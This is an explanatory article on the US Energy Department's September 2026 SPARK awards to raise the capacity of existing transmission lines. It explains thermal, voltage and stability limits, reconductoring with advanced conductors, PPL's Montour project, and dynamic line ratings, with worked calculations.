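# The US Energy Department's September 2026 grid awards: how 31 projects are meant to add 23 gigawatts from existing power lines

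## What was announced, and what limits the power a line can carry

On 24 September 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced that it intended to help fund 31 projects in 26 states that would let the existing grid carry more electricity. The department's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) puts the total cost at $5.25 billion, including $1.9 billion of federal money, and the added capacity at more than 23 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is a billion watts). Daly (2026), in the Associated Press report *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power*, says that is enough for 16 million homes.

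### The programme behind the awards

The money comes through SPARK (Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades), the new name for the third round of the Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP). GRIP awards competitive grants to utilities, states, tribes and others, and the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 authorised up to $10.5 billion for it over five years. The Department of Energy ran the first two rounds for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. According to its programme page, it renamed the third to match a new emphasis on replacing wires and on other ways of getting more from existing lines.

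The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the round on 12 March 2026 with *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026), which asked for concept papers by 2 April and full applications by 20 May. The slides of DOE's *SPARK Informational Webinar* and a law firm's summary, *DOE Releases $1.9 Billion Funding Opportunity for Grid Upgrades and Expansion* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2026), match these dates, but the programme page lists earlier ones, starting with 25 February. DOE had hoped to choose the winners in August and announced them in late September. It planned to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027, after negotiating terms with each recipient, which is why the September release describes an intention to fund.

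Applicants competed in three topic areas, each resting on its own section of the 2021 law:

- **Grid resilience** was for grid operators, line owners, generators and similar companies. Their projects had to expand what existing lines can transfer and also make disruptions, such as those from wildfires, less likely or less harmful.
- **Smart grid** was open to businesses, non-profits, universities, governments and tribes, for sensors, automation and control software. New wires alone did not qualify here; they had to support the digital equipment.
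- **Grid innovation** was for states, tribes, local governments and utility commissions. DOE wanted large projects across several jurisdictions, above all ones that would serve big new users of electricity or strengthen the links between planning regions.

In all three areas, DOE favoured projects that could start working quickly and that stayed within existing rights of way, the strips of land where a line may legally stand. DOE expects the recipients to put new wires on more than 1,500 miles of line, with new towers in places, and to add sensors, controls and software across nearly 21,000 miles. How much this helps a given line depends on what limits the power it can carry.

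### Power, voltage and current

DOE's 23 GW measures the rate at which the upgraded lines could deliver additional energy. A line that delivers 1 GW for one hour has delivered one gigawatt-hour of energy, which household bills count in kilowatt-hours. The energy consumers get from the upgrades therefore depends on how many hours a year the lines use the added capacity.

Power is the product of current and voltage. Current, measured in amperes, is the rate at which charge flows through the wire, and voltage is the energy that each unit of charge carries. *Amping Up the Grid* (Kelly, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a report from the energy policy group ClearPath, uses much the same definitions. A utility can send the same power as a large current at low voltage or a small current at high voltage. Utilities prefer high voltage because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current,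 so doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. American alternating-current lines typically run at between 69 and 765 kilovolts (kV), according to the Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), a draft released for comment in July. Lines at 230 kV and above generally carry power over long distances.

Transmission lines carry alternating current on three sets of wires, or phases, whose voltages rise and fall a third of a cycle apart. Engineers quote the voltage V between any two phases. Between one phase and the ground the voltage is lower, V/√3, so three phases that each carry a current I deliver 3 × (V/√3) × I, which simplifies to √3 × V × I. One correction remains:

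P = √3 × V × I × power factor

The power factor is the share of the product that does useful work. It falls below 1 when current and voltage do not peak at the same instant. For a 230 kV line carrying 1,000 amperes, √3 × 230,000 × 1,000 is about 398 million volt-amperes, or 398 MVA. That is 398 megawatts (MW) at a power factor of 1 and 378 MW at 0.95. Engineers usually rate lines in MVA because all of the current heats the wire, including the part that does no useful work.

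Under the formula, a utility has two main ways to send more power down a line. It can raise the voltage, which may require different towers, or raise the current, which better wires and more accurate ratings allow.

### Heat, voltage and stability

Three limits apply to every line, and the lowest of them governs.

The thermal limit exists because current heats the conductor (the metal wire), making it expand and sag towards the ground. If it sags far enough, it can touch a tree or something else in or near the right of way. At still higher temperatures the metal anneals, which softens it and permanently reduces its strength. Engineers therefore set a maximum temperature for the wire, often around 100 °C, and calculate the current that would heat it to that temperature in assumed weather. Iowa State University's *Transmission Line Design Information*, a set of lecture notes, recommends cautious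 assumptions of summer air at 30 to 45 °C and a wind of only 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second. The resulting current is the line rating, the most that an operator allows on the line under those conditions. The same wire could safely carry more on a cold or windy day, and some of the SPARK projects rely on that.

Voltage sets the second limit. A line's electrical properties cause the voltage to drop between its sending and receiving ends, and under heavy load the drop grows with the current and the line's length. Substations have to stay close to their design voltage because too much or too little can damage equipment and reduce how much power the network can transfer. An operator may therefore have to cap the flow on a line even when its wires are still cool.

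The third limit, stability, concerns whether the system settles back to its normal voltage and frequency (60 cycles a second in the United States) after a shock such as a short circuit or the sudden loss of a generator. On a single line the main quantity is an angle. The alternating voltage at the sending end runs slightly ahead of the voltage at the receiving end, and if one ignores the small resistance of the wires, the power that flows is

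P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the angle by which one leads the other, and X is the reactance, the line's opposition to changes in current. Power reaches its maximum when δ is 90 degrees. Beyond that point a wider angle delivers less power, and the generators at the two ends can fall out of step. Planners stay well below the peak. The Iowa State notes use a ceiling of 44 degrees, whose sine is about 0.69, so roughly 30% of the theoretical maximum stays in reserve. Because X grows with every mile, a longer line reaches that ceiling at a lower power.

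Which limit applies depends on the line's length. Notes from Iowa State University illustrate this with the St. Clair curve, a planning guide that expresses the most a line can carry as a multiple of its surge impedance loading, the load at which voltage stays level from end to end. Short lines can carry about three times that load and are limited by heat. Medium lines are limited by a 5% voltage drop, and long lines by the 44-degree angle. In the notes' example, a 765 kV line has a thermal limit of about 6,800 MVA. According to the curve, it can carry about 4,700 MW if it is 100 miles long, but under 1,700 MW, a quarter of its thermal limit, if it is 500 miles long.

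The curve can be applied roughly to the 230 kV line above. With a surge impedance of 400 ohms, a typical value according to the notes, the line's natural load is 230,000² / 400, or about 132 MW. Three times that is 397 MW, almost exactly the thermal figure for 1,000 amperes. At 100 miles, the limit on the curve is about 278 MW. Installing wires rated for 1,500 amperes would therefore raise the capacity of a short line of this kind by half, but would add very little to the 100-mile line unless the utility also installed equipment to support the voltage.

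The curve is a guide, and the limit on a real line also depends on its design and on the strength of the grid at each end. Modellers still use similar cut-offs. *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026) assumes that favourable weather adds no capacity to lines longer than 100 km (62 miles), because voltage or stability limits tend to constrain them. On shorter lines it caps the gain at 30%, partly because a transformer or protective relay may reach its limit before the wire does.

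### Surviving the loss of any one element

Operators cannot load every line to its own limit, because equipment fails. Planners and operators follow a rule known as N-1, which requires the rest of the system to stay within its limits when any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator, is out of service. When a line trips, its power shifts to the remaining paths almost instantly, before anyone can intervene, so those paths must already have spare capacity.

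Suppose two identical 230 kV lines, each rated at 398 MVA, are the only link between a group of power stations and a city. Together they could carry nearly 800 MVA, but if one failed at that load, the other would have to carry twice its rating. The operator therefore limits the pair to a total of 398 MVA (a little more in practice, since wires can withstand a short overload). If the utility rewires one line to carry 600 MVA, the safe total is still 398 MVA, because the upgraded line may be the one that fails. The total rises to 600 MVA only when the second line is rewired too.

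This is why engineers distinguish a line's rating from transfer capability, which is the power that can move reliably from one area to another over all the lines between them. In a real network with hundreds of paths, planners find transfer capability by simulating one failure after another. They may also keep a general margin. *A Comprehensive Test System for Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) provides a model network for planning studies and limits each line's loading to 80% of its thermal limit, which would be about 319 MVA for the 230 kV example.

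When a line reaches its limit, the operator turns down cheap power stations on one side of the bottleneck and runs more expensive ones on the other. This congestion cost American consumers an estimated $21 billion in 2022 and $11 billion in 2023, according to the Department of Energy's draft needs study, and most of the cost arose in about 5% of the hours. An upgrade that relieves a congested line in those few hours can therefore be valuable even if the line has spare capacity for the rest of the year.

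### Why an existing route is usually quicker

A new line along a new route would also relieve a bottleneck and, unlike an upgrade, could reach a place that has no line. But long lines take a long time to complete. They may need approvals from federal, state and local authorities in several states. The utilities along the way have to agree on who pays, which often leads to a dispute about who benefits, and people who live near the route frequently object.

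Estimates of the delay differ because they measure different things. Kelly and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that federal permits, where a line needs them, take 4.3 years on average and have taken as long as 11. The figure comes from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, which found that long-distance lines are more likely than others to need a federal environmental review. *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy* (Berlin and Willey, 2026) gives six and a half years for a permit, based on a trade group's fact sheet. *Transmission Impact Assessment* (Wiser, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of around ten years from first development to completion, across more than 30 projects begun since 2005. Berlin and Willey cite those ten years as permitting time alone, which overstates how long permitting takes. One of the slowest projects,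 the SunZia line in New Mexico and Arizona, was on course to take nearly 20 years.

Few such lines are completed. Wiser and colleagues count 56 miles of new high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 2,500 miles a year from 2013 to 2015. The total for 2024 was 322 miles, according to *Reconductoring Existing Wires for Infrastructure Reliability and Expansion REWIRE Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page brief from Senator Welch's office for a Senate bill. Utilities still brought between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles of new, upgraded or rebuilt line into service each year from 2016 to 2023, by DOE's count, but most of their spending went on replacing old equipment and on local needs.

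The owner of an existing line already has the land, and the neighbours already live with the line. Senator Welch's office and EESI, an energy and environment institute in Washington, both estimate that replacing wires takes 18 to 36 months. EESI puts a new line at 10 to 15 years. Both favour the technique, and their estimate best fits simpler projects. The 2035 Report (2024) describes a project in which the utility Xcel put higher-performance wire on its existing towers after giving one agency 30 days' notice. Construction took eight weeks and doubled the current the line could carry. Projects that also replace towers disturb more ground and can need more permits. The SPARK rules allow recipients up to 48 months.

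Grids still need new routes, even with quicker upgrades. In a model of the Texas grid that Kelly and colleagues commissioned, new wires on existing routes supplied nearly three quarters of the capacity added by 2030 when demand from data centres was high. A plan that relied only on such rewiring with commercially mature technology could fall short by 2030.

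## Replacing the wires: reconductoring and rebuilding

Reconductoring replaces a line's wires with ones that carry more current, while keeping the route and most of the towers. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that DOE defines it as replacing existing lines with higher-capacity conductors.

A rebuild replaces the towers as well. Utilities choose it when the old towers are worn out or too weak for the new wires, or when they want a second circuit (another set of three phase wires) on the same land. PPL Electric Utilities rebuilt a 16-mile line in York and Cumberland counties, Pennsylvania. According to local broadcaster FOX43, PPL replaced a single 230 kV circuit on lattice towers from the 1960s with two circuits on taller steel poles. The work took about a year, cost $44 million and doubled the line's capacity.

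Raising the voltage is a separate choice, though it often comes with a rebuild. Converting a line from 115 to 230 kV doubles the power that a given current delivers. It also quadruples the line's natural load, which grows with the square of the voltage, so a higher voltage is useful on long lines, where better wires alone add little capacity. The conversion requires longer insulators, wider gaps between the wires and different transformers, and old towers often lack the room. For a new line, unlike these options, the utility first has to acquire a route.

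DOE expects the SPARK recipients to "reconductor or rebuild" more than 1,500 miles of line. Neither its announcement nor its funding page splits that figure between the two methods. *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, an Associated Press report (Levy and Daly, 2026), uses the vaguer phrase "component enhancements". *U.S. Boosts T&D Overhauls with SPARK Investments*, from the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, also combines the two in its count of more than $15 billion of such projects across the country. The split would be useful to know because replacing only the wires can take weeks, while a rebuild can take a year or more.

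The 1,500 miles equal only 12% to 17% of the new, upgraded and rebuilt line that utilities brought into service each year from 2016 to 2023. This assumes DOE is counting circuit-miles, in which a mile of route with two circuits counts twice. DOE also required applicants to combine the capacity they gained from reconductoring with other technologies that make the grid more efficient or flexible, according to *DOE Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring*, Stanford's summary of the rules for its researchers.

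### Why a hot wire sags

The standard American conductor is ACSR (aluminium conductor, steel reinforced). Strands of hard aluminium carry nearly all the current, and a core of steel strands provides much of the strength. Both metals expand when current heats the wire. Aluminium lengthens by about 23 millionths per degree Celsius, and steel by about half that. Because the strands pull against each other, a typical ACSR wire lengthens by about 19 millionths per degree.

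That sounds negligible, but the towers stay where they are, so all the extra length has to hang between them. For a wire with sag D across a span of length L, the length of the wire is approximately

L + 8D² / 3L

The formula gives a length of 300.44 metres for a wire that spans 300 metres and sags 7 metres at 20 °C. That is 44 centimetres more than the straight distance between the towers. Heating the wire to 100 °C adds another 46 centimetres, roughly doubling the excess length. Because the excess length depends on the square of the sag, the sag grows by a factor of about 1.4, to 10 metres. In practice, the extra 46 centimetres lowers the wire by slightly less than 3 metres, because the tension falls as the wire sags and the metal contracts a little.

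Long periods above roughly 90 to 100 °C also anneal the aluminium, undoing the hardening the strands gained from being drawn through dies. Taller towers would leave room for more sag, but the strands would still lose strength.

### Cores and strands that tolerate heat

Advanced conductors change both the core and the strands.

The strands can be made of aluminium that the manufacturer has already annealed. Further heat does this aluminium little harm because it is already soft, and it conducts electricity slightly better than hard aluminium. It adds little strength, so the core has to carry most of the load. Manufacturers also often give the strands a trapezoidal cross-section to fill the gaps that round strands leave. This fits about 20% to 30% more aluminium into a wire of the same diameter. A thicker wire would catch more wind and ice and put more strain on the towers.

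Annealed aluminium strands around a steel core make a conductor called ACSS (aluminium conductor, steel supported), which can run at 200 °C or more. As the wire heats up, the aluminium expands faster than the steel and goes slack. The steel then holds the tension, and the wire lengthens at the same rate as steel. In the 300-metre span, if the steel carried the tension throughout, the wire would reach the same 10 metres of sag at about 150 °C instead of 100 °C. Running it at 200 °C would require almost another metre of clearance.

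A core of carbon fibre set in resin removes most of that constraint because it expands by less than two millionths of its length per degree. If the core carried all the tension, heating the wire from 20 to 180 °C would lengthen it by 8 centimetres and increase the sag from 7 metres to 7.6. Real wires sag somewhat more because the aluminium carries part of the tension until it goes slack.

Engineers have two main objections to carbon cores. The first is that these lines can sag more than ACSR lines under heavy ice, even though they sag less in summer heat. The hard aluminium on an ACSR line helps to hold up the extra weight, but the soft aluminium used with carbon cores helps very little, and a carbon core stretches more than steel. Manufacturers offer thicker or stiffer cores to reduce the sag, at extra cost. The second objection is that a crew can crack the core by bending the wire too sharply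 during installation, and the strands around it may hide the damage. Careful training and inspection reduce that risk, but a utility used to steel has to pay for both, and for special fittings.

How much current does the extra heat tolerance allow? A wire settles at the temperature where the heat it gains equals the heat it loses:

I²R + sunlight = heat lost to wind + heat radiated

A current I heats a wire of resistance R at a rate of I²R. An ACSR wire 28 millimetres thick, at 100 °C in 40 °C air with a light wind of 0.6 metres per second, loses about 121 watts per metre and gains about 22 from the sun. The current can therefore add about 99 watts per metre without heating the wire above 100 °C. At that temperature the resistance is about 0.094 ohms per kilometre, so the limit is roughly 1,000 amperes.

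At 180 °C, a carbon-core wire of the same thickness loses about 317 watts of heat per metre, so the current may supply 295. The wire's resistance is about 0.091 ohms per kilometre, almost the same as the old wire's, because the extra aluminium lowers resistance about as much as the higher temperature raises it. The current limit is about 1,800 amperes, and nearly all of the gain comes from the higher temperature.

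The table applies the same calculation to the main types at the same thickness. The temperatures are typical maximums for continuous use, and prices vary with the order and the metal market.

| Conductor | Highest temperature | Resistance at 20 °C | Current limit | Price of the wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSR: steel core, hard round strands | 75–100 °C | Baseline | About 1,000 A at 100 °C | Baseline |
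| ACSS: steel core, annealed trapezoidal strands | 200–250 °C | About 20% lower | About 1,550 A at 150 °C; 1,850 A at 200 °C | Somewhat higher |
| Carbon-fibre core, annealed trapezoidal strands | About 180 °C | About 25% lower | About 1,800 A at 180 °C | Roughly 2 to 4 times |
| Ceramic-fibre and aluminium core, heat-resistant aluminium alloy strands | About 210 °C | Similar | About 1,750 A at 210 °C | Usually higher than carbon |

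Utilities have used ACSS for decades. Where the towers are tall enough for it to run at 200 °C, it can carry as much current as a carbon-core conductor for much less money. Carbon cores make the most sense where the existing clearance is tight and installing new towers would be expensive or slow.

### A 230 kV line with new wires

Suppose a utility uses carbon-core wire to raise the current limit on a 20-mile, 230 kV line from 1,000 to 1,800 amperes. The line's power limit rises by 80%, from 398 to 717 MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, the additional 319 MVA is 303 MW.

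The heat lost in three phases is 3 × I² × R. Over 20 miles (32.2 km) the losses are:

- Old wire at 1,000 amperes: 9.1 MW, or 2.3% of the line's 398 MVA.
- New wire at 1,000 amperes: about 6.8 MW, because it has more aluminium and runs cooler.
- New wire at 1,800 amperes: 28.5 MW, or 4.0% of 717 MVA.

Advanced conductors cut losses by a quarter or more, as their advocates often claim, if the line keeps carrying the same current. At the new full load, losses are about three times what they were, and the additional 19.4 MW lost is about 6% of the added capacity.

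But few lines run at full load all year. Suppose this line is full for 5% of the hours and carries 600 amperes the rest of the time. The average loss would then be about 3.3 MW with the old wire and 3.6 MW with the new one, even though the new wire delivers 80% more power in the busy hours. Losses would rise more on a line that is heavily loaded most of the time, and its owner might prefer a second circuit or a higher voltage.

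Some utilities expect gains larger than 80%. Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, says new conductors could more than double the capacity of two line segments, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026). DOE has selected the proposal, which would cost $75.6 million, including $37.0 million of federal money. A gain on one segment raises the whole line's rating only if everything else in the path can carry the same current.

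### What can cancel the gain

Power on the example line also passes through switches, circuit breakers, measuring equipment and short connecting wires in the substations at each end. If one switch is rated for 1,200 amperes, it limits the line to 478 MVA, and the utility can use only 80 of the 319 MVA of extra capacity it paid for in the wires. Replacing the switch usually costs little compared with replacing 20 miles of wire, but a transformer costs far more and can take years to arrive. Engineers may also have to reset the protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault and can wrongly do so under a very heavy load. When PPL rebuilt its 16-mile line, it also upgraded the switchyard and substation at the ends.

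A line can also have two owners. PPL Electric Utilities (2024) asked the state regulator to let it reconductor about a third of a mile of the 230 kV line between Springfield and Gilbert, up to the point where another company's ownership begins. Replacing so short a stretch is worthwhile if it is the weakest part of the line. But if the other company's wires have a lower rating, PPL's work adds no capacity until that company upgrades too.

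On a long line, voltage or stability limits the power flow before heat does, and new wires barely affect either limit. The line's reactance depends mainly on the spacing of its phases and the number of wires in each phase, so replacing the wires with others of the same thickness in the same positions leaves it almost unchanged.

Voltage can become a problem on shorter lines too. Current creates a magnetic field around the wires, and sustaining it takes reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and is measured in MVAr. The reactive power a line uses is 3 × I² × X, where I is the current and X is the reactance. For a 20-mile line with a typical reactance of 0.8 ohms per mile, that is 48 MVAr at 1,000 amperes and 156 MVAr at 1,800. If nearby equipment cannot supply the increase, the voltage at the receiving end falls. Utilities can prevent this by installing capacitors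 at the substation. On a very long line, they can also put capacitors in series with the wires to offset part of the reactance. Offsetting 40% of it raises the stability limit by two thirds, because the power a line can carry at a given angle is inversely proportional to X. Rebuilding a line can also lower its reactance, because new towers can hold two or more wires per phase, which raises the thermal limit as well.

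The last difficulty arises when a utility rewires one line but leaves a neighbouring parallel line unchanged. Under the N-1 rule, the old line must be able to take over if the new one fails. The old line can also limit the pair when both are working, because power divides among parallel paths according to their impedance (resistance and reactance combined), regardless of their ratings. If a utility rewires one of two identical 398 MVA lines running side by side, they still share the flow almost equally. When the old line reaches its 398 MVA limit, the new one is carrying about the same amount, which is little more than half its capacity. To use the rest, the utility has to upgrade the old line or install equipment that shifts power onto the new one.

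### PPL's Montour project

Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the SPARK selections at a PPL facility in Allentown, Pennsylvania. PPL's own award is for the Montour Grid Resilience and Advanced Reconductoring Project (PPL Electric Utilities, 2026). The company will receive up to $71.5 million to modernise 29.3 miles of an existing 230 kV corridor (Pennsylvania Business Report, 2026).

Levy and Daly, who covered the event, give the grant and the approximate length, but no conductor type, capacity gain, total cost or completion date. Federal money covers 36% of the cost of the SPARK projects as a whole and 49% of the Ameren proposal. If the federal share for Montour is in that range, the project would cost between $146 million and $198 million, or about $5 million to $7 million a mile. PPL's earlier 16-mile rebuild cost $2.75 million a mile, and the federal grant for Montour alone comes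 to $2.4 million a mile. Prices have risen since the earlier project, and the new one may include substation work, but these figures suggest more than a change of wires. The project may well include new towers, despite "reconductoring" in its name.

PPL was planning rebuilds around its Montour substation before SPARK existed. In May 2025, PPL Electric Utilities (2025) asked the state regulator for permission to rebuild the two circuits between the Montour and Saegers substations, starting that August. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) issued its order on the request in July. The line is about 12.7 miles long, and its 1970s towers are rusting. *Montour-Columbia 230 kV Transmission Line Rebuild Project* (2025), a PPL Electric Utilities fact sheet for residents, describes a second planned rebuild. The 29.3 miles may include one or both of these lines, but this can't be confirmed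 from the 2025 documents, which predate the grant.

If they do overlap, part of the federal money will support work that PPL had reason to do anyway. Wright said he did not know whether the SPARK projects in general would have gone ahead without grants. Many were under consideration, he said, but their owners had not committed to them. A grant could also improve a rebuild that was already due, for example by paying for better wires than the utility would otherwise have chosen. A higher-capacity conductor adds comparatively little to the cost once a crew is replacing rusting towers.

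PPL told reporters that two data centres in its territory came online in 2026, that six more are under construction, and that its peak demand could quintuple by 2032. A planning document from PJM (2026), the regional grid operator, describes one customer's facility in Washingtonville, close to Montour, that would take 200 MW when it opens in 2028 and about 1,500 MW by 2032. PPL proposes to serve it by splitting both Montour–Saegers circuits and building a $55 million switchyard with a 144 MVAr capacitor bank to help keep the voltage up.

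At 230 kV, 1,500 MW is nearly 3,800 amperes. Suppose that splitting the two circuits gives the switchyard four connections, which share the load equally. If one failed, the other three could carry only 3,000 amperes if each were rated at 1,000, but 5,400 if each were rated at 1,800. This is why a utility might want stronger wires there, although PPL's actual ratings may differ and the rest of the network would also have to deliver that much power to the area. The timing could be tight, because the customer has asked for service from May 2028, and SPARK's 48-month limit would let a project that starts in January 2027 run until the beginning of 2031.

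### Cost and speed against new lines

The best-known study of reconductoring's potential is *Accelerating transmission expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way*, published in 2024 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues found that composite-core wires could roughly double the capacity of existing routes at a reasonable cost. They then added reconductoring to a model of the American power system in which new routes were hard to build. In the model, reconductoring supplied more than 80% of the new transmission capacity between regions needed to get over 90% of the country's electricity from clean sources by 2035, and it saved the power system $180 billion by 2050.

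Those results depend on the scenario. Reconductoring's share is so large partly because the model restricts new lines. The scenario also aims for a clean grid by 2035, which is no longer a federal goal. And reconductoring can double a line's capacity only if heat is what limits the line and the terminal equipment can handle the added current.

More recent modelling, such as the 2026 Texas study by Kelly and colleagues, starts from growth in demand. The two studies used different models to answer different questions, but in both, reconductoring accounts for the largest share of the capacity the grid can add soon. Neither shows that a given line will achieve the gain, because that requires an engineering study of the line and its neighbours.

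The usual claim is that reconductoring adds capacity for less than half the price of a new line, even with wire that costs two to four times as much as ACSR. This is plausible when the towers stay, because the utility avoids buying land and building foundations and towers, which make up much of the cost of a new line. If many of the towers need replacing, most of that saving disappears. Utilities can find out how many do only by inspecting them, and many American lines are more than 50 years old. Putting new wire on a tower that will need replacing in ten years is poor value, which is a good reason to rebuild a line like Montour–Saegers instead.

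Grant totals are a poor guide to the cost per mile. In an earlier GRIP round, the Department of Energy awarded $600.6 million to a California project that includes reconductoring more than 100 miles of line. That works out to about $6 million a mile, but the grant also pays for other work, including a better process for connecting new power plants.

Speed is the stronger argument for reconductoring, although officials have raised expectations that will be hard to meet with new wires. Howland (2026) reports in *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* that DOE expects the SPARK projects to come online in "record time". Wright hoped some improvements would be working before the winter of 2026–27. Sensors and software might be ready by then, but most rewired lines will not be, since some awards may not be final until January and PPL's 16-mile rebuild took about a year.

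Outages are one reason for the delay. Crews normally switch a line off to replace its wires, and while it is off, the rest of the grid must be able to withstand another failure. Operators therefore prefer to schedule the work in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and a long line may need several seasons. On a heavily loaded line, the outage can cause expensive congestion.

Utilities can avoid the outage by working on live lines, but this costs more and requires specialist crews. American Electric Power did so in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, where it finished putting carbon-core wire on about 240 circuit-miles of 345 kV line in 2015. The region was growing fast and had few other lines to rely on, so switching these off for months was not realistic.

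## Getting more from the same wires: sensors, flow control and software

A utility can also get more from a line while leaving its wires alone. Grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) are the sensors, controls and software that do this, and most of them need short outages or none. There are three main kinds:

- Dynamic line rating recalculates a line's rating from actual or forecast weather, in place of a fixed cautious value.
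- Power flow control uses devices in substations or on towers to shift power from a full line to one with room.
- Topology optimisation is software that finds lines or connections for operators to switch in or out, so that less power crowds onto one path.

DOE expects the SPARK recipients to deploy GETs across nearly 21,000 miles of line, about 14 times the length that will get new wires. New wires take much more work per mile because crews have to string every mile of them. By comparison, a few dozen sensors can cover a long line, a weather model can cover a whole network, and one flow-control device changes the loading of every line around it. DOE does not break down the 21,000 miles by technology, and its announcement does not make clear whether a line that gets both new wires and sensors counts towards both totals.

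### Solving the heat balance for current

Engineers calculate a fixed rating once, from the heat balance for hot and nearly still air. For a dynamic rating, software solves the same balance again every hour or every few minutes. In terms of current, the balance is

I = √((heat lost to wind + heat radiated − heat from the sun) / R)

where R is the wire's resistance at its highest permitted temperature. Because of the square root, it takes four times the net cooling to double the current.

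The 28-millimetre ACSR wire from the earlier examples has a net cooling of 99 watts per metre in 40 °C air with a wind of 0.6 metres per second across the line. Its current limit is therefore √(99 / 0.000094), or about 1,025 amperes.

In a cool, breezy hour, with air at 10 °C and a wind of 3 metres per second, the wind removes 302 watts per metre and radiation removes 52. The sun adds 22 watts of heat per metre, so the net cooling is 332 watts per metre and the limit is about 1,880 amperes. The table shows three other cases for the same wire in full sun.

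| Weather | Heat lost (watts per metre) | Current limit | Change from the fixed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C, 0.6 m/s across the line (the fixed rating) | 121 | 1,025 A | None |
| 10 °C, 0.6 m/s across the line | 175 | 1,275 A | +24% |
| 10 °C, 3 m/s across the line | 354 | 1,880 A | +83% |
| 10 °C, 3 m/s along the line | 169 | 1,250 A | +22% |
| 40 °C, 0.3 m/s across the line | 96 | 890 A | −13% |

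In a hot hour with the light wind assumed in the fixed rating, the dynamic rating equals the fixed one. If the wind drops by half, the wire's real limit is 13% below the fixed rating. An operator relying on the fixed rating would not notice, so a dynamic rating sometimes makes a line safer by lowering its limit.

Wind direction matters nearly as much as speed. A breeze along the wire removes only about 40% as much heat as the same breeze across it, so a line that turns a corner can be cool on one side of the bend and hot on the other. Trees and hills also shelter some spans, and the hottest span sets the limit for the whole line. A case study of five deployments, described in Electric Energy Online (2025), found that dense vegetation can reduce the wind's cooling and that extra-high-voltage lines suit dynamic ratings well, partly because of their taller towers and wider rights of way.

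As with new wires, weak substation equipment or a voltage or stability limit can cancel much or all of the gain.

### What operators must do already

A simpler method, the ambient-adjusted rating, adjusts for air temperature alone and keeps the cautious assumption about wind. It gives a gain of 24% at 10 °C (second row of the table).

Order 881 of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) calls for American operators to use hourly line ratings based on forecast temperatures. FERC issued the order in 2021 and set a deadline of July 2025, according to St. John's *This software firm has a plan to take grid-enhancing tech nationwide*, a June 2026 article for the news site Canary Media. The order doesn't require dynamic ratings, but regional grid operators must be able to accept them from line owners who want to use them. FERC's Order 1920 of 2024 requires planners to consider dynamic ratings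 and flow control, according to the Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America’s Power Grid* (2025), but they can decide against both.

The 2021 rule changes the baseline for measuring gains. In the breezy hour, the dynamic rating is 83% above the fixed rating but only 47% above the ambient-adjusted one, which the operator should already be using. Published estimates often use the fixed rating as the baseline. The World Resources Institute, for example, estimates that almost all lines with fixed ratings could carry at least 10% more 90% of the time. Some of that extra capacity should have become available when the rule took effect.

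SPARK does not clearly separate the kinds of line rating. Slides from the Department of Energy's *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring* webinar list ambient-adjusted ratings among the systems that the smart grid money could support. A recipient's forecast therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of rating it starts from.

### Sensors, weather models and fibre

Dynamic ratings need local weather, above all the wind at the height of the wire. Utilities can get it in several ways.

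One way to estimate how strongly the air is cooling a line is to clamp sensors onto the conductors. A typical sensor measures the wire's temperature and current, and often its sag. Software then calculates the cooling from the wire's temperature and the heat added by the current and sun. This works best on a loaded line. A lightly loaded wire is barely warmer than the air, so a small error in temperature causes a large error in the estimated cooling. Other sensors sit on the towers and monitor the wires optically or through their electromagnetic fields.

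A second way is to use only software, weather forecasts and grid data. This costs little to extend to every span, but a forecast can miss the effect of a valley or a row of trees. Open Access Technology International (OATI) is a Minneapolis company whose software nearly every North American grid operator uses. In May 2026 it applied for SPARK money to add dynamic ratings to that software. St. John reports that OATI aimed for 10% to 20% more capacity across the participating systems by 2030, with the first real gains expected in the project's third and fourth years.

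Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a third way at the Allentown event, "using fibers that are already in the transmission lines" to measure temperature and wind, Levy and Daly report. Many lines have an optical ground wire, a cable above the conductors that protects them from lightning and contains glass fibres for communications. An instrument at the substation, called an interrogator, sends pulses of laser light down a fibre. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back, and vibration or a change in temperature alters the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where along the fibre it was scattered, so software can estimate the wind span by span.

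According to an enthusiastic article in Electric Energy Online (2025), fibre can monitor thousands of circuit-miles after a short installation at substations, while sensors typically assess one span. But the ground wire containing the fibre does not carry the line's load current, so its temperature differs from the conductors'. The fibre provides weather data, and software still has to calculate the conductors' temperature. Lines without an optical ground wire would need one first, and SPARK accepted projects that add it while replacing the conductors.

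Grid operators decide the day before which power stations to run, so they have to forecast tomorrow's rating as well as measure the current one, and forecasting is harder. A wrong forecast can leave them little time to react. Suppose the example wire is carrying its full 1,880 amperes in the breezy hour and the wind falls from 3 to 0.6 metres per second. Each metre of wire then takes in 354 watts of heat and gives off 175. Warming a metre of this wire by one degree takes about 1,300 joules, so the wire, already at its limit of 100 °C, starts to heat up by about 8 °C a minute. The operator has a few minutes to reduce the flow.

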